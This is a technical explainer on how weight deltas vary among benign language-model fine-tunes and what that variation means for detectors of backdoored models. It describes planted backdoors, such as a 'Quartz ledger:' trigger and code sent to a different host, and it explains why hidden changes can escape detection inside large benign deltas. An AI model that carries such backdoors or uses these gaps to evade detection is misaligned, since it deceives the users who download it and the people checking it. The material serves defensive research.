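# How much weight deltas vary among benign fine-tunes, and what this means for backdoor detection

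## Weight deltas and the detectors that read them

A weight delta is the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned language model and those of the public model it was trained from. Security researchers study weight deltas because a fine-tuned model can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted in training, and the delta contains every change the training made, including the backdoor. But benign fine-tuning, such as teaching a model Finnish or tax law, also changes the weights, sometimes heavily, so a program that flags unusual deltas can only work if it has an accurate baseline for normal ones.

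### Base models, fine-tunes and backdoors

A language model's weights are numbers arranged in matrices, with several matrices in each layer. The *base model* is the public model a developer starts from. Fine-tuning means training the base model further on new data, and the resulting model is called a *fine-tune*.

In *full fine-tuning* the training may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and learns a small addition to it. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the adapted matrix as W₀ + (α/r)BA, so the delta is

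ΔW = (α/r)BA.

Here B is a tall matrix with r columns, A is a wide matrix with r rows, and α is a scaling constant. The developer chooses r before training, and the rank of the product BA cannot exceed it, however long training runs. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has 131,072. B is set to zero at the start of training, so the adapter's delta also starts at zero.

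*Continued pretraining* is further training on large amounts of raw text, often to add a language or a specialist domain. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning mostly in how much data it uses.

Developers share fine-tuned models and adapters on *model hubs*, websites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload them for others to download. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single base model, Llama-2 7B, were available to download in July 2025. Uploaders often don't publish their training data, so people who download a model have little besides its weights to examine.

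A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when a *trigger*, such as a secret phrase, is present in the input. In a small example from Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a model learns to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user's suggestion if the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a more harmful backdoor in a code-writing model. When given the trigger, the model wrote code that sent web requests to a different host from the one in the task. Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a tester happens to type the trigger. The main reason to examine the weights is that they contain the backdoor whether or not anyone types the trigger.

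### Measuring a delta

The weight delta for a single matrix is ΔW = W′ − W, where W is the base model's matrix and W′ is the fine-tune's. Researchers use summary measures because there are millions of differences, too many to inspect one by one.

The plainest is size. The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of all squared entries,

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²),

and the *relative delta norm* is ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, which *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) uses to express how strongly fine-tuning has modified a matrix. A value of 0.01 means that the change is 1% as large as the weights it modifies. For a whole model, one can pool all the matrices before dividing or average their separate ratios. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) distinguishes the two, and they need not agree, because matrices with large weights dominate the pooled figure. A third habit causes more trouble. *TopoTuner* (2026) divides each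 entry's change by that entry's own base value and then averages, which lets base weights close to zero inflate the result. Its figure for one full fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B is 26%, and nobody should set that beside a Frobenius ratio.

Two deltas of equal size can have very different shapes. The tool for describing shape is the *singular value decomposition*, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

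ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction (vᵢ) to one output direction (uᵢ), with a strength σᵢ called the singular value. The pieces are numbered from strongest to weakest. The *largest singular value*, σ₁, is the largest factor by which the delta can stretch any input vector. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖ΔW‖², so each direction's share of the squared norm is σᵢ²/‖ΔW‖².

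*Stable rank* compares the total with the strongest direction:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁².

Stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of a matrix whose singular values halve successively (1, ½, ¼, ...). The matrix has full rank, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3 because the first singular direction accounts for most of the squared norm.

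*Effective rank* takes the whole list of singular values into account. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, turn the singular values into proportions, pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), and take the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

The result is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are the same. The names are not standard. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors use "effective rank" to mean the stable rank, and Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use squared singular values in the entropy formula, which gives lower numbers. Here, both terms have only the meanings defined above.

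The *share of changed entries* is the fraction of weights that moved, which depends on the cutoff used. *TopoTuner* counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.000001, whereas Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, counts the entries whose stored values are identical in the two files.

Finally, a *per-layer profile* gives one number for each layer, showing where the model changed. Zhao and colleagues add up the squared Frobenius norms of a layer's four attention matrices and take the square root. *NormTune* (2026) instead adds up the absolute values of the entries, which gives many small changes more weight relative to a few large ones. Both measures grow with the size of the matrices as well as the size of the changes, so comparing layers by relative change requires dividing by the norm of the base weights.

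### A worked example: one norm, four changes

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4096² entries. If they have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the matrix's Frobenius norm is about 4096 × 0.02, or 82. If fine-tuning then changes the entries by a root-mean-square amount of 0.0001, the delta's norm is 4096 × 0.0001, or about 0.41, and the relative delta norm is 0.5%. This size is realistic, since *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports relative gaps of 0.35% and 0.94% for two models after supervised fine-tuning.

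Suppose first that the delta is pure noise, with each entry drawn independently. For an n × n noise matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1, the largest singular value is close to 2√n. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) explains this result, known as the Bai–Yin law. With n = 4096 and a standard deviation of 0.0001, σ₁ is 2 × 64 × 0.0001 = 0.0128, so the stable rank is (0.4096 / 0.0128)² = 1,024. Altaf gives the general formula for an m × n noise matrix, mn / (√m + √n)², which for a square matrix is a quarter of the full rank.

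At the other extreme, the whole change could lie along a single direction. Then σ₁ equals the norm, 0.41, and the stable rank is 1. The table adds two intermediate cases with the same norm.

| Delta with relative norm 0.5% | Largest singular value | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0128 | 1,024 | about 3,300 |
| Noise plus one direction holding 4% of the squared norm | 0.082 | 25 | about 3,280 |
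| Sixteen equally strong directions, as a rank-16 adapter could produce | 0.102 | 16 | 16 |
| One direction | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |

When a delta is noise plus one direction, a direction with only 4% of the squared norm lowers the stable rank from 1,024 to 25 but barely changes the effective rank. The delta is therefore diffuse by effective rank and concentrated by stable rank, and both descriptions are correct. Real updates look somewhat like this. When Altaf fully fine-tuned a small Qwen model on instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm on average, compared with 0.6% for noise of the same shape, and was followed by a long tail of weak directions.

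Rounding in storage can lower the measured share of changed entries. Developers often publish weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 rounds back to the old number. In the example, where the typical change is 0.0001, a large share of the entries near 0.02 would look unchanged.

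Even all the singular values of a weight delta together don't determine how it changes a model's behaviour. Altaf tested this with Qwen3-0.6B by comparing the official post-training update, which turns the base model into an assistant, with an update that had exactly the same singular values but random directions. The real update raised the base model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 59.5% to 64.5%, while the random one cut it to 5.8%. The two updates have identical norm, stable rank and effective rank. A detector built only on such measures can therefore detect hidden behaviour only if that behaviour gives the delta unusual singular values.

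### How a detector reaches a verdict

A *delta-based detector* decides from the weight delta alone whether a model is suspect. It begins by subtracting the base model from the suspect or, for an adapter, multiplying out BA. It then reduces the result to a list of *features*. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five for each of four attention matrices in one layer, twenty numbers in all:

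- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the entries, a measure of how much extreme values dominate

Other designs use the content of a delta as well as its shape. Bulut's script matches the delta's main directions against the model's vocabulary and lists the tokens that the delta affects most, and a language model then reads the list.

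The features mean little until there is something to compare them with, and that is the job of the *benign reference set*, a collection of clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Khilar shows how badly a detector can go wrong without one. He scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a delta acts on it, and did so for two clean fine-tunes that had nothing to do with each other. The scores correlated at 0.78. Most of what looked like a property of the fine-tune was really a property of the base model, which amplifies the same directions whatever one trains it on. Khilar's remedy is the usual one. For each feature x, the detector takes the mean μ and standard deviation s over the reference set and computes

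z = (x − μ) / s,

the number of standard deviations by which the suspect departs from normal.

The detector then combines the standardised features into one *score* and flags the model if the score passes a *threshold*. How it learns to combine them depends on the examples available. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, so they could train a classifier to separate the two groups and place the threshold in the gap between them. Bulut and Khilar assume a defender who has only clean examples, which is closer to most people's situation. Such a defender can only measure how unusual a model is compared with those examples.

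Three figures measure how well a detector works. The *true-positive rate* is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign models that it flags. Bulut's reviewer, for instance, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes (85%) and 7 of 320 benign ones (2.2%). Lowering the threshold, the score above which a model is flagged, raises both rates. The *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-alarm rate, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Users still have to choose a threshold, though, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a threshold set on one collection of models will suit another.

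Zhong and Raghunathan report a false-alarm rate below 1%. Their method monitors a model while it runs and flags suspicious inputs, so this rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged by mistake. It does not measure how many harmless models a detector would flag.

### Two questions about honest variation

Every step of the procedure depends on the reference set. Suppose the clean models in it have relative delta norms that average 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If an honest developer trains for longer and the model's delta norm reaches 1%, its z-score on that feature is 5, and the detector rates it as highly abnormal even though nothing is wrong with it. How many honest models such a detector must flag depends on how much honest *recipes* vary, where a recipe is the full set of training choices, including the data, learning rate, adapter rank and number format.

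The second concerns models whose benign change is large. In the worked example, the direction with 4% of the squared norm had a singular value of 0.082, more than six times the largest that noise alone produced, so it would stand out in a plot of the singular values. Suppose the same direction is added to a noise-like delta with a relative size of 10%, roughly what Altaf measured for the instruction-tuning stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B. The largest singular value from noise alone is then 0.256, and the direction no longer stands out. Subtracting the base model still gives the exact sum of the benign and hidden changes, but it does not separate them.

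Fine-tuning can leave a trace of a trigger without installing a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls also learned to recognise the trigger, and one of the methods ranked it just as high in them as in the backdoored models. Comparing a backdoored model only with its base model therefore cannot show whether a method detects the backdoor or just the fine-tuning. Detecting a backdoor within a large benign weight change depends on finding a mark of the hidden behaviour that benign training on similar material would not leave.

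## What model hubs contain and how to obtain a comparable delta

A benign reference set has to represent what honest developers upload, most of which is on Hugging Face. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) retrieved 2,942,466 public model records from the hub, covering images, speech and robotics as well as text. Only about 3% (97,940) had more than 100 downloads.

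The best count of language models alone is older, from early 2025. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examined every language-model repository on the hub and found 447,457 fine-tunes, 99.64% of the models it counted. The remaining 1,600 or so were base models. The count missed fine-tunes with no usable metadata, so the true share of fine-tunes is probably a little higher.

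Those fine-tunes vary in format and training method. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories from five popular model families, Wang and colleagues found that 388 (22%) held only adapters and the rest held full-size models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16% of the hub's downloads go to models made by continued pretraining and 21% to models made by supervised fine-tuning. Continued pretraining can change a model far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. About a third of all repositories contain at least one file that duplicates another, often because someone re-uploaded a popular model without modifying it. A defender who draws a reference set at random should remove unmodified copies, because their deltas are zero and lower the average.

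### What surveys have measured

Wang and colleagues studied deltas to save disk space. They subtracted Llama-3.1-8B from three of its fine-tunes, weight by weight, and plotted histograms of the differences. All three histograms were narrow, bell-shaped and centred on zero. The histograms were much wider when they subtracted the same base from three models of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, which has almost the same architecture but was pretrained separately.

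They also devised a measure called *bit distance*, the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights in two files:

D(w, ŵ) = (1/n) Σ H(wᵢ, ŵᵢ).

n is the number of weights and H counts the differing bits between two stored numbers, so identical files score 0 and 16-bit files score at most 16. The team computed this score for pairs among 311 models from the Llama-3, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and the models clustered clearly by family. Within a family, most differing bits were low-order and the sign almost never flipped, whereas differences between families were spread almost evenly over the 16 positions.

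To choose a cutoff, Wang and colleagues simulated weights and changes with standard deviations typical of real families. The expected distance within a family was between 3.5 and 6, and pairs from different families usually exceeded 6. The exception was Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, which are only about 4 apart but which they treat as separate families. They therefore set the threshold at 4, which classified 93.5% of pairs correctly. Since the simulated distances within a family run up to 6, this threshold will tend to reject the fine-tunes that changed most. It is therefore a poor way to collect a reference set, because it would discard the benign fine-tunes that a detector is most likely to flag.

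Bit distance is also a poor guide to the size of a change. In bf16, moving a weight from 0.015625 up to the next storable value changes it by 0.00012 and flips one bit. Moving it down to the previous value changes it by half as much but flips eight bits, because the number crosses a power of two.

In an earlier storage project, *FM-Delta*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that most full fine-tunes in cloud storage differed little from their pretrained models. They cut the space for up to ten GPT-NeoX-20B fine-tunes from 423 GB to 205 GB by storing one base model and compressed differences. A compression ratio shows that deltas are small and regular enough to compress, but a detector needs their norms and singular values, which can vary several-fold among models that all compress well.

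A fine-tune can also be compared with its base by behaviour. The *KL divergence* measures how much two models disagree about the probability of text. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated it on 10,000 text passages for 66 pairs of fine-tunes and bases. The median was 0.40 bits per byte, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for random pairs across types. So the typical fine-tune stays fairly close to its base. But quantisation, which involves no training and only stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, moved models by a median of 0.44 bits per byte at 8 bits and 0.49 at 4 bits.

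KL divergence can't be used to measure the size of a delta, because a large change in weights can come with a modest change in output. Kishino and colleagues also tracked the Pythia models through checkpoints saved during pretraining. Late in training, the squared distance the weights had travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding distance in behaviour grew as only about the 0.2 power of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps would then multiply the squared weight distance by about 10 and the behavioural distance by about 1.6.

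The fullest source on norms and ranks is Altaf, who measured only thirteen pairs of official releases, none above 8 billion parameters. In the seven pairs that compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the delta was 1–13% of the size of the weights. The Qwen2.5 code and maths models had deltas about as large as the weights. Stable rank ranged from 3.9% to 28% of full rank among the seven instruction-tuned models, though some of this spread may come from their different base models. A public tool called modeldelta sorts fine-tunes into bands by relative change (under 1.5%, 1.5–5%, 5–12% and above 12%). It places Llama-3.1 and Mistral in the second band and Gemma-2-9B in the last, but it provides no sample to support the bands.

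As of December 2026, no survey appears to report the norm, rank and layer profile of weight deltas for a large random sample of community fine-tunes. Claims about what a "normal" delta looks like rest on official releases and models that researchers trained themselves. Wang and colleagues had a suitable random sample but used it to measure how well it compressed.

### Finding the right base

Computing a weight delta requires knowing which base model to subtract. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model label on 568,496 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, or 29.6%. Some of the others have no base model, but many do. The labels are also unreliable because Hugging Face doesn't verify them. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important metadata field missing or wrong.

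Model cards, the description pages that uploaders write, often don't identify a model's direct parent, the model it was trained from. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with nothing useful about the parent. The remaining cards often named the original base model of the whole family instead. After reading 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the direct parent.

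Even an official label can be misleading about which checkpoint a model was fine-tuned from. Altaf compared the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its stated base and found a cosine similarity of 0.00 across all 112 matrices, which means their weights were unrelated. The model had actually been fine-tuned from a checkpoint on another branch of the same repository, where the cosine similarity was 0.995.

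Cosine similarity c gives a quick check on size. If the two sets of weights have about the same norm,

‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ ≈ √(2(1 − c)).

A cosine of 0.995 gives a relative delta of 10%, close to the 9.8% that Altaf measured directly, and a cosine of 0 gives 141%. A defender who subtracts an unrelated model should therefore notice that the delta is far too large. The delta's stable rank would not reveal the mistake, because it was 7.7% of the full rank for the difference between the unrelated OLMo models and 8.0% for the real fine-tuning delta.

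Closely related base models are harder to tell apart, because subtracting the wrong one still gives a plausible delta. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that reads about 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model and compares the sample with 37 known bases. The tool ranked the right parent first for all 13 fine-tunes and other derivatives tested, and it raised no false match in 107 wrong pairings. But the wrong pairings left out models from the same family, such as version 0.3 of Mistral-7B for a model trained from version 0.1. When a fine-tune matches both versions almost equally well, the tool reports a tie.

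The defender can often break such a tie by subtracting each candidate from the full weights and keeping the smallest delta. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the changes from separate training runs are nearly orthogonal. If so, subtracting the wrong sibling adds its difference from the true base to the delta, which increases the norm. This fits the OLMo case, where two exploratory runs from the same project had a cosine of 0.991 with the fine-tuned model, which corresponds to a delta of about 13%, compared with 10% for the right checkpoint.

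### Fine-tunes of fine-tunes, and merges

Developers also fine-tune models that are already fine-tunes. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced one IBM Granite model to 146 descendants over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts 7% of all downloads on models with two or more rounds of derivation. If W₀ is the original base, W₁ the first fine-tune and W₂ a fine-tune of that, then

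W₂ − W₀ = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁).

The size of a delta can depend heavily on which checkpoint it is measured from. OLMo 2 1B went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The final model's delta is about 9.8% of the weights when measured from the original base, and under 0.5% when measured from the preference-trained model. Both numbers are correct, but a reference set that mixes the two conventions will include variation unrelated to how the models were trained.

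The better starting point depends on whom the defender trusts. If the parent is an official instruction-tuned release, subtracting it removes a large benign change that could hide a small suspicious one. If the parent came from an unknown uploader, it might carry the backdoor, and subtracting it would remove the evidence. In that case the defender has to compare against the last trusted ancestor.

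*Merging* mixes the weights of several fine-tunes without further training. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found it about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. In the simplest case the merged delta is a weighted sum of the parents' deltas:

ΔW = λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂ + …

Averaging two fine-tunes whose deltas are orthogonal and equally large produces a delta with 1/√2, or about 71%, of either parent's norm. A hidden change present in only one parent shrinks to half its size, and the benign change around it spans more directions.

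A merge can also produce an unusual layer profile. The maker of NeuralPipe-7B-slerp chose mixing proportions that vary with depth, with opposite curves for the attention matrices and the other large matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the attention curve from the weights with a correlation of 0.999. The model's layer profile therefore partly reflects the merge configuration rather than training.

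Their method needs a list of candidate parents, and its results are less conclusive when the parents are similar. For Monarch-7B, it estimated mixing weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with the maker's published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two parents had nearly identical deltas and the merging method had added random noise.

### Changed shapes and converted files

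Subtracting one matrix from another only makes sense if their entries correspond. The most common obstacle is a change in vocabulary. A model's embedding matrix has one row per token, so if a developer adds 64 tokens for a new language, the matrix gains 64 rows and no longer has the same shape as the original. The defender can compare the rows for tokens that both vocabularies contain, matching them by token in case the order has changed, and treat the new rows separately. Altaf avoids the problem by leaving out the embeddings and the output layer, but a detector built this way can't detect changes confined to those matrices.

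Some developers change the number of layers. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, expands a 32-layer model to 48 layers. modelDNA cannot align these layers, so it reports no match. A detector should likewise return no verdict for such a model, since pairing layers arbitrarily would produce meaningless differences.

Differences in storage order can also distort the delta. Wang and colleagues noticed that many repositories store their matrices alphabetically by name while the base uses another order, so the defender has to match matrices by name, not by position in the file. Conversion to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, rearranges rows inside the query and key matrices of Llama-type models. If the defender forgets to reverse this, they subtract most rows from unrelated ones, and an untouched copy looks like a complete rewrite of those matrices.

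Quantisation adds errors to a model's weights that subtraction can't fully remove. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral-7B with its bf16 original and measured a cosine of 0.998. By the formula above, that is a relative delta of about 6%, well inside the range of Altaf's instruction-tuned models, even though the copy involved no training. The documentation warns that the tool can't distinguish a 4-bit copy from a light fine-tune. Quantising the base with the same settings before subtracting would reduce an unmodified copy's delta to zero, but it can't recover changes that were too small to survive 4-bit rounding.

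A published adapter gives the delta, (α/r)BA, without any subtraction. But many people merge the adapter into the base and publish the full-size model instead. Merging adds (α/r)BA to the base weights and rounds the sum, so subtracting the base gives (α/r)BA plus rounding noise.

That noise can change the apparent rank greatly, depending on the measure. The matrix in the earlier worked example is 4096 × 4096, and its weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose a rank-16 adapter for it has sixteen equally strong directions and a relative norm of 0.5%. Rounding the merged weights to bf16 adds an error of about 0.000033 per entry, a third of the typical change. The stable rank rises from 16 to about 18, but the effective rank rises to about 2,000 because it counts the thousands of weak directions that rounding adds. A detector that uses effective rank would put the same adapter in different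 categories depending on how its author uploaded it.

### The bf16 grid

Rounding affects even ordinary full fine-tunes. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of robot-control models, states that a change smaller than |w|/512 to a bf16 weight w always disappears, because the neighboring bf16 values are between |w|/256 and |w|/128 away.

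For example, a base weight saved in bf16 might be 0.0200195, and the next larger value that bf16 can represent is 0.0201416. If fine-tuning adds 0.00005, saving the model in bf16 rounds the weight back to 0.0200195, and the recorded delta is zero. If fine-tuning adds 0.00007, the weight rounds up, and the recorded delta is 0.00012. A file in fp32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between values, would record either change almost exactly.

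The effect on a whole matrix depends on how large the changes are relative to the grid spacing. The table is based on the assumptions that the weights and the changes both follow bell curves, that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and that rounding happens once, when the developer saves the model.

| Typical change per entry | Saved as | Entries that look unchanged | Relative delta norm |
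|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | fp32 | almost none | 0.50% |
| 0.0001 | bf16 | about 32% | 0.52% |
| 0.00001 | fp32 | almost none | 0.05% |
| 0.00001 | bf16 | about 88% | 0.03% |

For the larger change, rounding to bf16 sets a third of the entries to zero but hardly affects the norm, because the other entries are rounded up about as often as down. For the smaller change, the norm falls by about 40%, and the changes that survive are mostly in weights near zero, where bf16 values are more closely spaced. Where changes survive therefore depends as much on this spacing as on where training changed the weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) found this loss in real releases, with 26–79% of entries at exactly zero in the preference-training and reinforcement-learning deltas of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

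The differences are much larger if the developer also keeps the weights in bf16 during training. Suppose the optimiser moves a weight of 0.02 by 0.00001 at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction. With an fp32 working copy, the steps add up to 0.001, about eight bf16 grid steps, and most of that survives the final save. With bf16 weights, each step is too small to reach the next grid point, so the weight rounds back to 0.02 every time and the delta is zero. *What a Weight Update Buys* gives the cutoff for Adam, the usual optimiser, which moves each weight by about the learning rate per step. Weights larger than 256 to 512 times the learning rate never move. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that includes everything above roughly 0.005, or about four fifths of the weights in the example.

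Altaf discovered this by accident when his first round of fine-tunes, trained with bf16 weights, left most weights unchanged. He discarded those runs and kept fp32 copies from then on, which was right for studying what training does. But a reference set should include deltas from bf16 training, because hub users train that way.

The defender can remove part of the discrepancy by converting every model to bf16 before subtracting, so that an fp32 upload goes through the same final rounding as the others. But this can't reproduce the rounding at each training step, and uploaders seldom say which kind of working copy they used. Two developers with the same data, learning rate and number of steps can therefore upload benign models whose delta norms differ several-fold.

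## How learning rate, training length and data determine the size of a delta

Learning rate and training length can change the norm of a benign delta a hundredfold, compared with several-fold for number formats. A short calculation from the optimiser's update rule explains the larger effect.

### From one step to a whole delta

Each training step computes a *gradient* for every weight, the rate at which the model's error on the current batch of examples would change if that weight changed. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares. It moves the weight against the gradient by

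η · m / √v,

where η is the learning rate. If a weight's gradient is 0.003 at every step, then m and √v are both 0.003 and the step is η. If the gradient is 3 at every step, the step is still η. The size of the gradient drops out, so the distance a weight travels in T steps depends on η, on T and on how well the steps agree in direction.

Over T steps, a weight moves by ηT if every step goes the same way, but only about η√T if the directions are random, because most of the steps cancel. Adam's averaging of gradients doesn't change the random case over a long run. With Adam's usual setting, random gradients partly cancel within the average m, so a typical step is only 0.23η, but neighbouring steps then resemble each other and cancel less, which offsets their smaller size.

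With η = 0.00001 and T = 1,000, a weight moves between 0.0003 and 0.01. The table shows this range and two others as relative delta norms, for weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 as in the earlier example.

| Learning rate | Steps | η√T | Relative delta norm if steps are random | Relative delta norm if steps agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.00032 | 1.6% | 50% |
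| 0.00002 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 10% | 1,000% |

All three recipes are ordinary, yet the random-walk estimate of delta size differs 200-fold between the first and the last. The 1,000% figure is unrealistic because it would make the delta ten times as large as the weights, and training steps don't keep pointing in the same direction for that long.

Real training mixes the two cases. Suppose each step has a consistent part of size ρη and the rest is random. Then the weight moves about

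η √(ρ²T² + (1 − ρ²)T).

With ρ = 0.03, the consistent part hardly matters after 100 steps, contributes about half of the squared distance after 1,000, and would dominate after 10,000 if ρ stayed the same. But ρ usually falls during training, because the gradients lose their common direction as the model learns the task.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found both kinds of movement in one experiment. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating the omitted rules, but they could still interpret them in a prompt for orders of magnitude more steps. The number of steps before the models stopped generating the rules was proportional to 1/η, and the number before they stopped interpreting them was proportional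 to 1/η². The two formulas predict the same scaling for the time a weight takes to travel a fixed distance d, since ηT = d gives T = d/η and η√T = d gives T = (d/η)².

The drift continued long after the models' output had changed. An honest developer who keeps training can therefore end up with a much larger delta but almost the same visible behaviour.

The formulas are less accurate for a change in learning rate at a fixed number of steps. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image model CLIP on eight tasks with learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001. By the formulas, the norms should have differed tenfold, but they differed five- to sevenfold throughout the network. The runs with the higher learning rate probably reached a good solution sooner, and their later steps partly undid one another. If language models behave the same way, the 200-fold spread in the table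 shrinks to between 80- and 125-fold, which is still very large for a detector that uses the norm as a feature.

η√T isn't a strict minimum either. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. They trained on 2,818 examples for four epochs (passes through the data) in batches of eight, with a learning rate of 0.000025 for most of the network. If each batch produced one update, T was 1,409 and η√T was 0.00094. The delta's norm was 6.34, which is a root-mean-square change of 0.00031 per weight, a third of the estimate. A falling learning rate would explain part of the gap, and so would updating the weights only once every few batches.

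The relative norm was smaller still, at 0.44%, because Laya's weights are large, with a norm of 1,427.2, or about 0.07 per weight. The same change in a model whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 would give a relative norm of 1.5%.

Models can perform similarly even when their deltas differ substantially in size. Fine-tuning raised Laya's accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%. When Khan and colleagues scaled the whole delta down by half, accuracy was 89.6%, and when they scaled it up by half, it was 91.8%. The deltas differed up to threefold in size, but the accuracies stayed within three points of one another. Yoshida and colleagues rescale deltas to make models easier to merge, then briefly retrain the rescaled model on the original's predictions to recover any lost accuracy. A developer can therefore change the norm for honest reasons, without intending to change the model's behaviour.

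### Schedule, batch size, weight decay and optimiser

Most developers lower the learning rate during training. A linear decrease to zero multiplies ηT by 0.5 and η√T by 0.58. The popular cosine schedule, which falls slowly at the start and end and faster in between, multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.61. Either schedule therefore shrinks the delta by at most a factor of two compared with a constant learning rate.

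Batch size affects both the number of training steps and the noise in each gradient. If a developer makes the batches four times as large and keeps the number of epochs the same, training takes a quarter as many steps. Averaging over more examples also halves the noise in each gradient, so the consistent part ρ roughly doubles. Both ρT and √T fall by half, and so does the delta. Developers often raise the learning rate when they enlarge the batch, and doubling it would return the delta to its original size.

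When one batch contains the whole dataset, there is no sampling noise, and *Model Merging* (2026) shows that one epoch of plain gradient descent produces a delta of exactly −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. Because plain gradient descent doesn't divide by √v as Adam does, the size of this delta depends on the size of the gradient, and thus on how badly the base model performed on the data.

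*Weight decay* shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In AdamW, a common version of Adam, it multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. After T steps at a constant learning rate, this adds about −ηλT·W to the delta, where W is the base matrix. With λ = 0.1, the added term is 0.1% of the base weights for the middle recipe in the table and 2% for the longest. The term is too small to matter in short runs, but in long runs it gives unrelated fine-tunes a common component.

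Some developers pull the weights toward the base model instead of toward zero, as ordinary weight decay does. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, modified Adam this way to keep deltas small. Across four tasks and two small language models, scores changed by about three points or less, and sometimes rose. In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary weight decay made the models forget the deleted rules sooner, while a pull toward the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the forgetting.

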